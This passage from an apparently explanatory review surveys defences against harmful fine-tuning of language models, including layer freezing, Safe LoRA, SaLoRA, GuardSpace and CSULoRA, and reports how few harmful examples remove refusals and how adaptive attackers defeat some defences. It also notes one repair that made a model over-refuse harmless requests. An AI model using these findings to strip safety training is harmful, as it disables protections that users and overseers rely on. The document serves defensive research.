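| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The frozen models gave fewer harmful answers on all six, and the matched freeze did little except on Qwen. This is good evidence that the lower layers have some special role. But the benefit ranges from a few points on Llama to about half of the unsafe answers on the larger OLMo.

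The share of all answers that contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard rose from 7% without a freeze to 30% with it. Only one of these 535 answers was garbled, so the improvement did not come from incoherent answers. Two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. For instance, the frozen Llama answered a request to teach people to bully others online with advice to be respectful and kind. The phrase search does not count that answer as a refusal, although it gives no help with bullying. The freeze therefore preserved somewhat more of the models' safety than the refusal scores suggest, but most models still gave harmful answers to most requests.

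The freeze worked better with fewer harmful examples. Lee and colleagues chose the number of examples separately for each model, because some models stop refusing sooner than others. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze up to recovery depth | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
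| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

Llama and the smaller OLMo refused almost as often as before fine-tuning, and far more often than with the matched freeze. On Llama, the protection held at 10 examples but had failed by 25. Yi's result was just as good, but the matched freeze did nearly as well. On that model, freezing most of the layers at either end was enough to weaken the effect of the training. The larger OLMo is missing from the table because 5 or 10 harmful examples did not remove its refusals even without a freeze.

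A provider is more likely to encounter harmful examples mixed into an ordinary dataset. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama, with 100 examples in total. When 5% were harmful, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without a freeze and at most 6% with the matched freeze. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%, and at 35% it refused almost none.

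The model still got most of the benefit of fine-tuning with the layers frozen. Its loss on new task questions, where lower is better, fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it.

These percentages might not hold for larger datasets. In a set of 100 examples, 5% is five harmful ones, the same number Llama withstood when trained on harmful data alone. In a set of 10,000, it would be 500. Lee and colleagues never varied the size of the mixed dataset, so it isn't clear whether the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, though an attacker can increase both by adding more.

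### Finding a behaviour and defending it are different problems

Researchers who edit facts in language models had run into a similar problem. A common way to find where a model stores a fact is causal tracing, which is also a form of patching. Researchers scramble the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original internal state at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the correct prediction returns. The layers where the most returns seem the natural place to edit the fact.

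*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests that assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of a rank-one edit to the same layer. If tracing showed where to edit, the two should have been positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at the layer that editors usually chose and close to zero at most other layers.

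The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, to see whether tracing was more useful for those. Tracing never explained more than about an extra 3% of the variation.

Average edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that each layer adds information to a running total, so a change in one layer can override what others have contributed. On this view, any given fact could be stored in many layers, and tracing finds the ones where it happens to be. They tested only simple facts in two older models, so their result alone doesn't establish anything about refusal. But Lee and colleagues found much the same pattern with refusal. When they froze the layers that patching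 had identified, training removed refusals by changing other layers.

The problem is worse for a defender who freezes layers than for someone editing a fact, because the defender has to block every place where training could override refusal, while the editor needs only one place where the edit works.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defence that protects a particular part of a model:

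1. **Test it against an attacker who knows about it.** Besides the freeze, Lee and colleagues tried a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, which an attacker who knew about it defeated.
2. **Report where it stops working.** On Llama, the freeze looks excellent with five harmful examples and useless with 100, so either result alone would mislead.
3. **Measure refusals of harmless requests too.** One attempt to restore refusals in Qwen reached 98% on harmful requests, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
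4. **Compare it with a matched control.** The result for Yi shows why this matters for freezes. The same goes for projections, since simply shrinking the update did as well as a method modelled on Safe LoRA when the attacker had adapted to the defence.
5. **Give the defender a warning sign.** A detector that was meant to flag updates too damaged for the repair method caught only 3 of 14 failures.

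The checks are useful beyond layer freezing. For example, SPA trains only the weights least critical to safety, and it beat a matched control, but only on harmless tasks. We can't tell from those results whether it would protect against the harmful examples that layer freezing failed to stop.

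## Projecting updates with respect to safety directions

Freezing protects one part of the network, but harmful training can bypass it by changing other parts. Projection lets every adapted matrix change, but the defender edits the direction of the change. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed *Safe LoRA*, the version that researchers usually compare later methods with. It requires only the weights of two models and some arithmetic after fine-tuning, with no safety data or extra training.

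### How Safe LoRA edits an adapter

For each matrix that has an adapter, Safe LoRA works as follows:

1. Take the weights of an aligned model, which has had safety training, and subtract those of an unaligned one, so that V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned). Developers of open models often release a suitable pair, as Meta did with the base and chat versions of Llama 2.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.
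3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C and measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, use CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

V is meant to capture the direction in which safety training moved the matrix. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning damages safety when it moves the weights in a direction very different from V. But V also includes all the other changes that turn a text predictor into an assistant, such as those that make it follow instructions and hold a conversation.

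They also tried a V that ought to isolate safety better, using a chat model that harmful fine-tuning had already broken as the unaligned model. The results were almost the same. Either both versions of V capture safety about equally well, or the method doesn't depend much on what V contains.

### Turning an update and shrinking it

A true projection removes part of an update and leaves the rest at full size, but multiplying by C also rescales what remains. Suppose safety training raised the top-left weight of a 2 by 2 matrix by 0.2 and changed nothing else, so V = diag(0.2, 0). Then VVᵀ = diag(0.04, 0) and ‖V‖ = 0.2, so C = diag(0.2, 0). A true projection onto the same direction would be P = diag(1, 0).

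Now suppose fine-tuning adds 0.07 to the top-left weight and 0.24 to the bottom-left one.

| | Top-left | Bottom-left | Size of update | Cosine similarity with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original update | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After a true projection | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| After multiplying by C | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, Safe LoRA would replace this update. The true projection keeps 28% of the update's size, while C keeps only 5.6%. The similarity test can't detect this difference because cosine similarity ignores length.

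The extra shrinkage depends only on the size of V. If safety training had moved the top-left weight by 2 instead of 0.2, C would be diag(2, 0) and would double the surviving part of the update, even though the original update would be just as dangerous.

More generally, C multiplies the update in each direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is how far safety training moved the matrix in that direction. If σ were 0.2 in all 4,096 directions of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, ‖V‖ would be 12.8 and C would shrink any update to 0.3% of its size.

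Hsu and colleagues present C as a fast substitute for an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took them about 250 times as long to compute. But if V is square and has full rank, as the difference between two trained matrices usually does, this formula simplifies to the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the exact version cut a harmfulness score from 4.66 to 1.18, though rounding errors in the matrix inversion might explain the drop. Either way, C is better understood as a different operation than as an approximation of the exact projection.

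### How much of the adapter survives

In their first test, Hsu and colleagues trained adapters on harmful examples alone and then applied C to every adapted matrix. GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 and usefulness from 1 to 10.

| Model | Version | Harmfulness | Usefulness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 1.058 | 6.31 | 3.03% |
| | LoRA | 4.66 | 4.54 | 95.76% |
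| | Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 6.34 | 3.03% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 1.097 | 5.18 | 7.27% |
| | LoRA | 4.637 | 5.85 | 94.85% |
| | Safe LoRA | 1.10 | 5.05 | 6.36% |

The Safe LoRA models are almost indistinguishable from the originals, as they would be without their adapters. On Llama-3, even the gain in usefulness from fine-tuning disappeared. Deleting the adapter is the ideal response to purely harmful data, so this test can't show whether Safe LoRA separates harmful from useful learning.

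In a second test of Safe LoRA, the training data mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 conversations to summarise, so fine-tuning also taught a useful skill. On Llama-2, Hsu and colleagues projected only seven adapters, about 11% of the total. The attack success rate fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, slightly below the 9.7% of a model trained on the summaries alone. The summarisation score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still well above the 34% measured before fine-tuning.

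Llama-3 required projecting about 35% of the adapters, which lowered the attack success rate from 20.6% to 10.3%. Adding a few safety examples to the training data instead did slightly better, at 8.5%, with nearly the same summarisation score.

These results are much more encouraging, but the comparison lacks a control that simply deletes or shrinks the same adapters. That control matters because Lee and colleagues found that shrinking by an equal amount worked as well as a similar projection against an attacker who had adapted to it.

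### Other ways to use safety directions

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes its directions from one model's outputs instead of from the difference between two models. It runs about 300 harmful prompts, with refusals as answers, through the model and finds the directions in which each layer's outputs are largest. If the columns of U are those directions and I is the identity matrix, SaLoRA multiplies the adapter's output by I − UUᵀ throughout training, so the adapter can't add anything along them. Safe LoRA instead keeps the part of an update that lies inside its chosen subspace.

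In the SaLoRA paper's tests, models fine-tuned on harmless Alpaca data gave considerably fewer harmful answers with SaLoRA than with Safe LoRA. The table shows the share of harmful answers with rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

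Mistral was safer after fine-tuning with SaLoRA than before, so the method must do more than preserve existing refusals. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken the model's other features, leaving its safety features relatively stronger. Their test was fairly easy for SaLoRA because the test prompts came from the same benchmark as the prompts that defined its safety directions.

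The restriction can also make learning harder. Li, Si and colleagues initialize the adapters with directions that matter for the new task. Without this step, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA at learning commonsense reasoning.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which works on the inputs to each weight matrix. It builds a projection P that maps the inputs from a sample of harmful prompts to zero, and places P in front of the adapter. The layer computes W′x + BAPx, where W′ holds the frozen weights and BA is the adapter. For those prompts Px = 0, so the adapter adds nothing, however training changes it. Each layer therefore passes the same input to the next layer as it did before training, so the protection extends through the network.

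That guarantee covers new harmful prompts only as far as their inputs resemble those in the sample. It also requires directions in which the harmful inputs have no component at all. The inputs from a few thousand words of harmful text would usually have at least a small component in all 4,096 directions of a typical layer, so a practical version presumably has to treat small components as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

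GuardSpace also initializes its adapters from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts. WSR-Tune's change of basis similarly uses harmful inputs to determine what to protect, but GuardSpace restricts which inputs an adapter can respond to.

AsFT applies a restriction of this kind at every training step. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it as keeping each step in line with the safety subspace, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as a penalty on movement in harmful directions. Unlike a projection, a penalty still allows movement in those directions if it benefits the task enough. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with AsFT and with GuardSpace. GuardSpace had an average harmfulness of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28%, compared with 14.4% and 26% for AsFT.

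### Replacing the threshold with gradual shrinkage

Safe LoRA treats updates just above and just below its threshold very differently. With a threshold of 0.35, it leaves an update with a similarity of 0.36 unchanged but drastically shrinks one with a similarity of 0.34. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this abrupt change with gradual shrinkage.

CSULoRA starts from the same V, but finds its main directions on both the input and output sides of the matrix. It then splits each update into four parts: one inside both sets of directions, two inside only one set, and one outside both. It keeps the first part whole and multiplies each of the others by

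1 / (1 + E/R),

where E is the part's squared size. R is the squared size of the part inside both sets, plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update.

Suppose the part of the update inside both sets has a squared size of 2, each part inside only one set has 1, and the part outside both has 6. R is 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5. CSULoRA keeps all of the part inside both sets, 71% of each part inside only one, and 29% of the part outside both. Even when the whole update lies outside both sets, CSULoRA keeps about 5% of it. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

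Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 instruction-following examples, 5% of which they had replaced with unsafe ones. The table compares the method with Safe LoRA at its default threshold and with SaLoRA.

| | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 40.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, task score | 73.6% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |
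| Gemma-3-4B, attack success | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, task score | 76.5% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma but not at all on Llama, so a provider can't assume its default threshold would suit a new model. SaLoRA had done best on harmless data in its inventors' tests, but it gave little protection here and did worse than plain LoRA on Gemma.

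CSULoRA protected both models. It kept about 60% of the improvement in task score on Llama and all of it on Gemma. These results are strong, but they come from a single random seed. The comparison also doesn't include an adapter simply shrunk by the same total amount, so it doesn't show how much the safety directions contributed.

### Choosing the settings by task accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA by fine-tuning two Llama and two Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers. They tried several adapter ranks, sets of adapted layers and lengths of training, then chose the version of each method with the best task accuracy, roughly as a customer might. They measured harmfulness as the share of answers to 1,840 harmful questions that Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

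| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
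| Qwen-3-4B, science | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA usually made the Llama models both less harmful and less accurate, but the larger Llama became more harmful after training on science. The smaller Qwen model improved on both measures, while the larger one improved on mathematics and got worse on science.

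The researchers also looked at the Safe LoRA versions with the lowest harmfulness. These were safer than plain LoRA on all four tasks for both Llama models, but sometimes much less accurate. On mathematics, the larger Llama's harmfulness fell to 2.5% and its accuracy to 49.7%. It had scored 45.9% before any fine-tuning, so it lost about five sixths of the accuracy gained with plain LoRA. Such a loss would be expected from a method that works mainly by shrinking updates.

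The largest apparent safety gain is probably overstated. Qwen-3-4B's harmfulness after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions was 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA. Llama Guard tends to misclassify incoherent answers as unsafe, which probably inflated the LoRA figure. Safe LoRA reduced the incoherence that this kind of training caused in the Llama models. If it did the same for Qwen, part of the 43-point improvement came from more coherent answers.

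### Testing whether the directions are special

The case for projection depends on the chosen directions being specifically related to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's, as Safe LoRA does. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each matrix by how much of this difference they accounted for. The top-ranked directions formed the candidate safety subspace. They trained one copy of the aligned model on mathematics and another on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace.

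The controls were projections of the same updates onto directions drawn at random from the same decomposition and onto directions from a random matrix. For a given number of directions, all three subspaces kept about the same share of an update's squared size. This makes the test fairer than most in this field, because any difference in behaviour must come from the directions rather than the amount removed.

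The table shows the results of keeping half the directions. Its controls are the random directions from the same decomposition. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics, before → full update | Top directions | Random directions | Harmfulness, before → full update | Top directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
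| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

In all five models, the top directions preserved more of both the mathematical ability and the harmfulness than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along these directions has an unusually large effect on behaviour, and that the directions aren't specific to safety.

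This is a serious problem for the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update inside such a subspace because it assumes that part is safe. Here that part was more harmful than an equally large part chosen at random. If Safe LoRA still protects a model, it more likely does so by shrinking the update than by choosing the right directions.

In Llama-2 7B, though, the effect was stronger for harmfulness than for mathematics. The top directions preserved about 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random ones 21%, compared with about 60% and 50% for mathematics. The top directions may therefore have some special connection to safety in that model, but it is the opposite of the one Safe LoRA needs.

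That might favour methods that remove the part of an update inside the subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with training data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful. As they removed more of the top directions, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy both fell. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but accuracy fell faster. On this evidence, a defender would do better to remove random directions.

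Other checks make it less likely that the results are artefacts. In two Qwen models, scores on a general exam barely changed when updates were projected, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

### Measuring the overlap between updates

The failure of one candidate subspace leaves open the possibility that a better one exists. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also measured how far different updates shared their main directions. If Q and R hold the main directions of two updates, as perpendicular columns of length one, the overlap is

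‖QᵀR‖² / (the smaller number of columns).

The overlap is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. It has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In a three-dimensional room, the floor and a wall share one line, so their overlap is 0.5, which is less than the average of 0.67 for two planes chosen at random. In thousands of dimensions, chance overlap is much smaller unless the sets of directions are very large.

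Safety training and harmful training push behaviour in opposite directions, so if both worked through one safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. The overlap measure ignores sign, so two updates that exactly cancel have an overlap of 1. In the aligned models, every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the strongest overlap was between the updates from mathematics training and harmful training. Safety training and harmful training were not the closest pair in any layer of any model.

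The mathematics and harmful updates might overlap partly because both came from short runs starting from the same aligned model. The alignment update came from a much longer process starting from the base model.

To get a purer safety update, Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models only on answers labelled safe. The strongest overlap was then between the mathematics and safety updates, which a shared starting point can't explain. But this training added little safety for the analysis to locate. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74.

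### What a linear test can miss

The same overlap measure gave a similar result for activations. Those for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems. This is compatible with the success of linear probes in telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because a probe can separate two sets of activations that span the same space. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and (1, 2) for two harmful requests, and (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) for two harmless ones. Both pairs span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sum of the entries is positive for both harmful requests and negative for both harmless ones.

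So this test can't rule out a simple linear boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that changing particular activations can strongly affect refusals in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable set of directions controls safety and nothing else.

Their projection tests also might have missed a direction that refusals depend on, because they ranked directions by how far alignment moved the weights, and the weights may have moved very little in that direction. Their projections acted only on the output side of each matrix, while GuardSpace restricts the input side, using directions from harmful prompts. Their results are therefore less direct evidence against GuardSpace than against Safe LoRA.

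Safety might also depend on structure that no fixed subspace captures. For instance, a change might be safe while another weight is positive and dangerous once that weight becomes negative. Ponkshe and colleagues studied only linear subspaces, so their results are evidence against linear safety subspaces but don't rule out separating safety from other abilities in some other way.

### Adding safety with an adapter

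Work on adding safety with low-rank adapters (LoRA), however, seems to suggest that safety can be at least partly separated from a model's other abilities. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* and *LoRA is All You Need* (2025) both found that LoRA could teach a model to refuse harmful requests with little loss of those abilities, which ought to be difficult if safety were inseparable from them.

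But these results show only that some change to the weights adds refusals without doing much damage. They don't show that refusals depend only on that change or will survive later training. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 1, where a and b are weights that both start at 0. Its existing mathematics ability depends only on b. Safety training raises a to 2, so the model starts refusing and its mathematics ability is unaffected.

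A customer then trains the model on a new kind of problem that requires b to be −3. This update is perpendicular to the safety update and leaves a at the value safety training gave it. But a + b is now −1, so the model no longer refuses.

The two kinds of training also have different goals. Researchers who train a model to refuse requests check that it keeps its other abilities, and can reject a version that loses them. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no such check on refusals.

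Kim and colleagues' noise test showed that refusals are also more fragile than a model's general usefulness. A small safety update may therefore do little harm to a model's mathematical ability, even if a mathematics update of the same size damages its refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, even extra safety training did not reliably make refusals last.

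## Why a safe starting direction may not stay safe

Freezing and projection usually protect the weights or directions that mattered for refusals before fine-tuning began. Springer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the directions that matter can change during fine-tuning, so a run that at first changes nothing that affects safety can still end up damaging it.

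Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and its refusals are sensitive to changes in only 1,000 directions. An update in a random direction would put, on average, one part in 8 million of its squared length into those directions, so it should hardly affect refusals. Yet training on harmless data often weakens them.

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning updates aren't random. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues take this approach, proving that when models are trained with a squared-error loss, fine-tuning on a few examples must change behaviour elsewhere by at least an amount that depends on how much the directions involved overlap. Springer and colleagues ask whether refusals can fail even when the directions barely overlap at the start.

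### Three conditions and a fourth power

Their argument uses the Fisher matrix F, which estimates the damage that a small update Δθ does to refusals as ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. They call the following three conditions together the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Few sensitive directions.** A small number of directions account for nearly all the sensitivity in F.
2. **A start at right angles.** The first fine-tuning step has almost no component in those directions.
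3. **Curvature that bends the path.** As the weights move, the gradient of the new task changes in a way that pushes them towards the sensitive directions.

The third condition needs some notation. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which records how that gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps), the weights have changed by

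−tg + ½t²Hg,

plus smaller terms. The first part is a straight line, which the second condition keeps away from the sensitive directions. The second part is the bend. If γ is the size of Hg within the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, the drift grows as ½γt². Damage grows with the square of the drift, which gives a safety loss of about γ²t⁴/8. So early in training, according to Springer and colleagues, safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

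They present this t⁴ growth as an explanation for sudden failures, since doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. But if an update overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the damage grows as t², which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small. If refusals fail within the first few steps, direct overlap is the more natural explanation.

The proof also assumes that the original model's safety behaviour is ideal (an appendix relaxes this), that the losses are smooth, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, usually with AdamW, which doesn't follow the gradient exactly. The result holds only for an initial period of unspecified length.

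### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a model has two weights, x and s, which both start at 0. The task loss is −x + cxs. The safety loss is ½λs², so refusals depend only on s.

At the start, the task gradient pushes x up and doesn't push s at all. As x grows, though, the term cxs makes it worthwhile to lower s. Since x is about t, training pushes s down at a rate of ct, and s drifts as −ct²/2. The safety loss is then ½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8. With c = 0.2 and λ = 100, the values are approximately:

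| Training time | x | s | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 8 |

Someone who checked only the first step would conclude that this task was perfectly safe.

Springer and colleagues go further and argue that projection fails because of the bend, unless the defender keeps updating the protected directions. The example doesn't support this. If s is frozen, it stays at 0 however strongly the task pushes on it, and the safety loss stays at 0 too. Projecting every step away from the s direction also keeps s at 0, and removing the s part of the update after training returns it to 0. Freezing s raises the task loss at time 2 only slightly, from about −2.2 to −2.

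The theorem covers unrestricted training, not training in which a defender blocks the sensitive directions throughout. It shows that a harmless first step doesn't guarantee that later steps will be harmless, a useful warning for anyone who screens datasets by their initial gradients. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, later summarised the theory more cautiously, writing that fixed protection can fail under these conditions rather than that it must.

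### When the sensitive directions turn

Even a complete freeze of the sensitive directions could fail, for example if changes to the other weights alter which directions are sensitive.

Suppose the task is the same but the safety loss is ½λ(s + 0.1x²)². At the start, small changes in x have almost no effect on safety, so any measurement there would still show s as the only sensitive direction. But at x = 2, the sensitive direction is (0.4, 1), which is partly along x. If s is frozen at 0, the safety loss is 0.5 when x reaches 1 and 8 when it reaches 2, the same damage as in the table above.

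Unrestricted training is much safer here because it lowers s by almost exactly enough to offset the rise in x, so the safety loss at time 2 is only about 0.01. The freeze causes the damage by preventing that adjustment.

This example also reveals a gap in the fourth-power proof. All three conditions hold, yet without the freeze the safety loss grows as t⁸, far slower than t⁴ early in training. When the proof combines its two main steps, it omits an error term of order t³. For small t, that term can be larger than the t⁴ term the proof is meant to establish, and can cancel it. The fourth-power result therefore needs a further condition to rule out this cancellation.

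An appendix on turning directions assumes that F changes at a limited rate and that a clear gap separates the sensitive directions from the rest. It then derives a limit on how fast the directions can turn, and finds that growth is still fourth-power if the coupling γ is larger than an allowance for turning. In the example above, the allowance is at least as large as γ, so that result doesn't apply, yet the main text describes turning as a minor correction. Because the appendix gives only an upper limit on turning, it doesn't prove that the directions turn in real models, or that a freeze fails when they do.

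Low-rank adapters are a simple case where sensitivity has to change. While the adapter's matrix B is still zero, changing its other matrix, A, does nothing, so every number in A would appear harmless if measured then. Once B is no longer zero, changes to A affect the model's answers.

A safe update direction can also become unsafe when training in other layers changes the inputs a matrix receives. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that computes a projection once, from a matrix's inputs on harmful prompts, and applies it to every update of that matrix. Suppose a harmful prompt initially produces the input (1, 0). The projection then allows only updates that respond to the second entry, so they don't change the matrix's output for that prompt. If training in other layers changes the input to (0.8, 0.6), the same updates start to affect the model's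 answer. The method also restrains the activations, which should limit this problem.

The other possibility is that different weights can produce the same behaviour. This explanation is more likely when the training data is harmful, as in the layer-freezing experiments, where the damage moved to layers that could still train. *Safety Anchor* (2026) confined harmful training to a small, randomly chosen part of the possible updates and found that it could still overcome a model's safeguards. Parts chosen this way are nearly perpendicular to one another, so many different weight changes must be able to produce the same result. But training could still make any update within each part, so this doesn't mean that a random change to the weights would do the same damage.

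### Experiments on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first checked whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They computed each matrix's gradient on 100 safe answers, compressed it to 4,096 numbers and built F from the results. A few directions dominated in every layer.

Some of that concentration is automatic, because an F built from 100 gradients can have nonzero sensitivity in at most 100 of 4,096 directions. The steep decline in sensitivity among those 100 is better evidence of concentration, but it doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues dispute that they are.

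They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
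| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues describe the damage as unavoidable, but Llama with LoRA was no more harmful after training on summaries or mathematics than before.

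For each run they also calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, which measures how far the finished update moved the weights in directions that were sensitive at the start. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets well. Bad medical and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, while summaries, mathematics and random Alpaca examples scored much lower.

The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. They raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap was not clearly different from that of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. The mathematics data also had low overlap, yet it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the financial advice. The overlap score seems to track the kind of data better than the harm it did.

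With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters may introduce strong new directions that the original F doesn't cover, or that the adapters' restricted form may make the bending stronger, so that a score based on the starting point doesn't capture it. The second explanation fits the theory, but they did not test it. They say that calculating the necessary curvature still takes too much computation.

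None of these experiments tests whether the update curves towards the sensitive directions during training. The overlap score uses the finished update, so it can't distinguish a run that moved towards those directions immediately from one that curved towards them later. The score also uses F measured at the start, so its success with full fine-tuning suggests, if anything, that the starting directions remain informative.

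### Signs of bending and turning in other models

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) tracked fine-tuning more directly, though in a model's activations rather than its weights. It used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" that points back towards the model's behaviour before safety training. The cosine similarity between the model's drift and this direction rose from 0.43 after the first update on harmless data to 0.65 by the twentieth.

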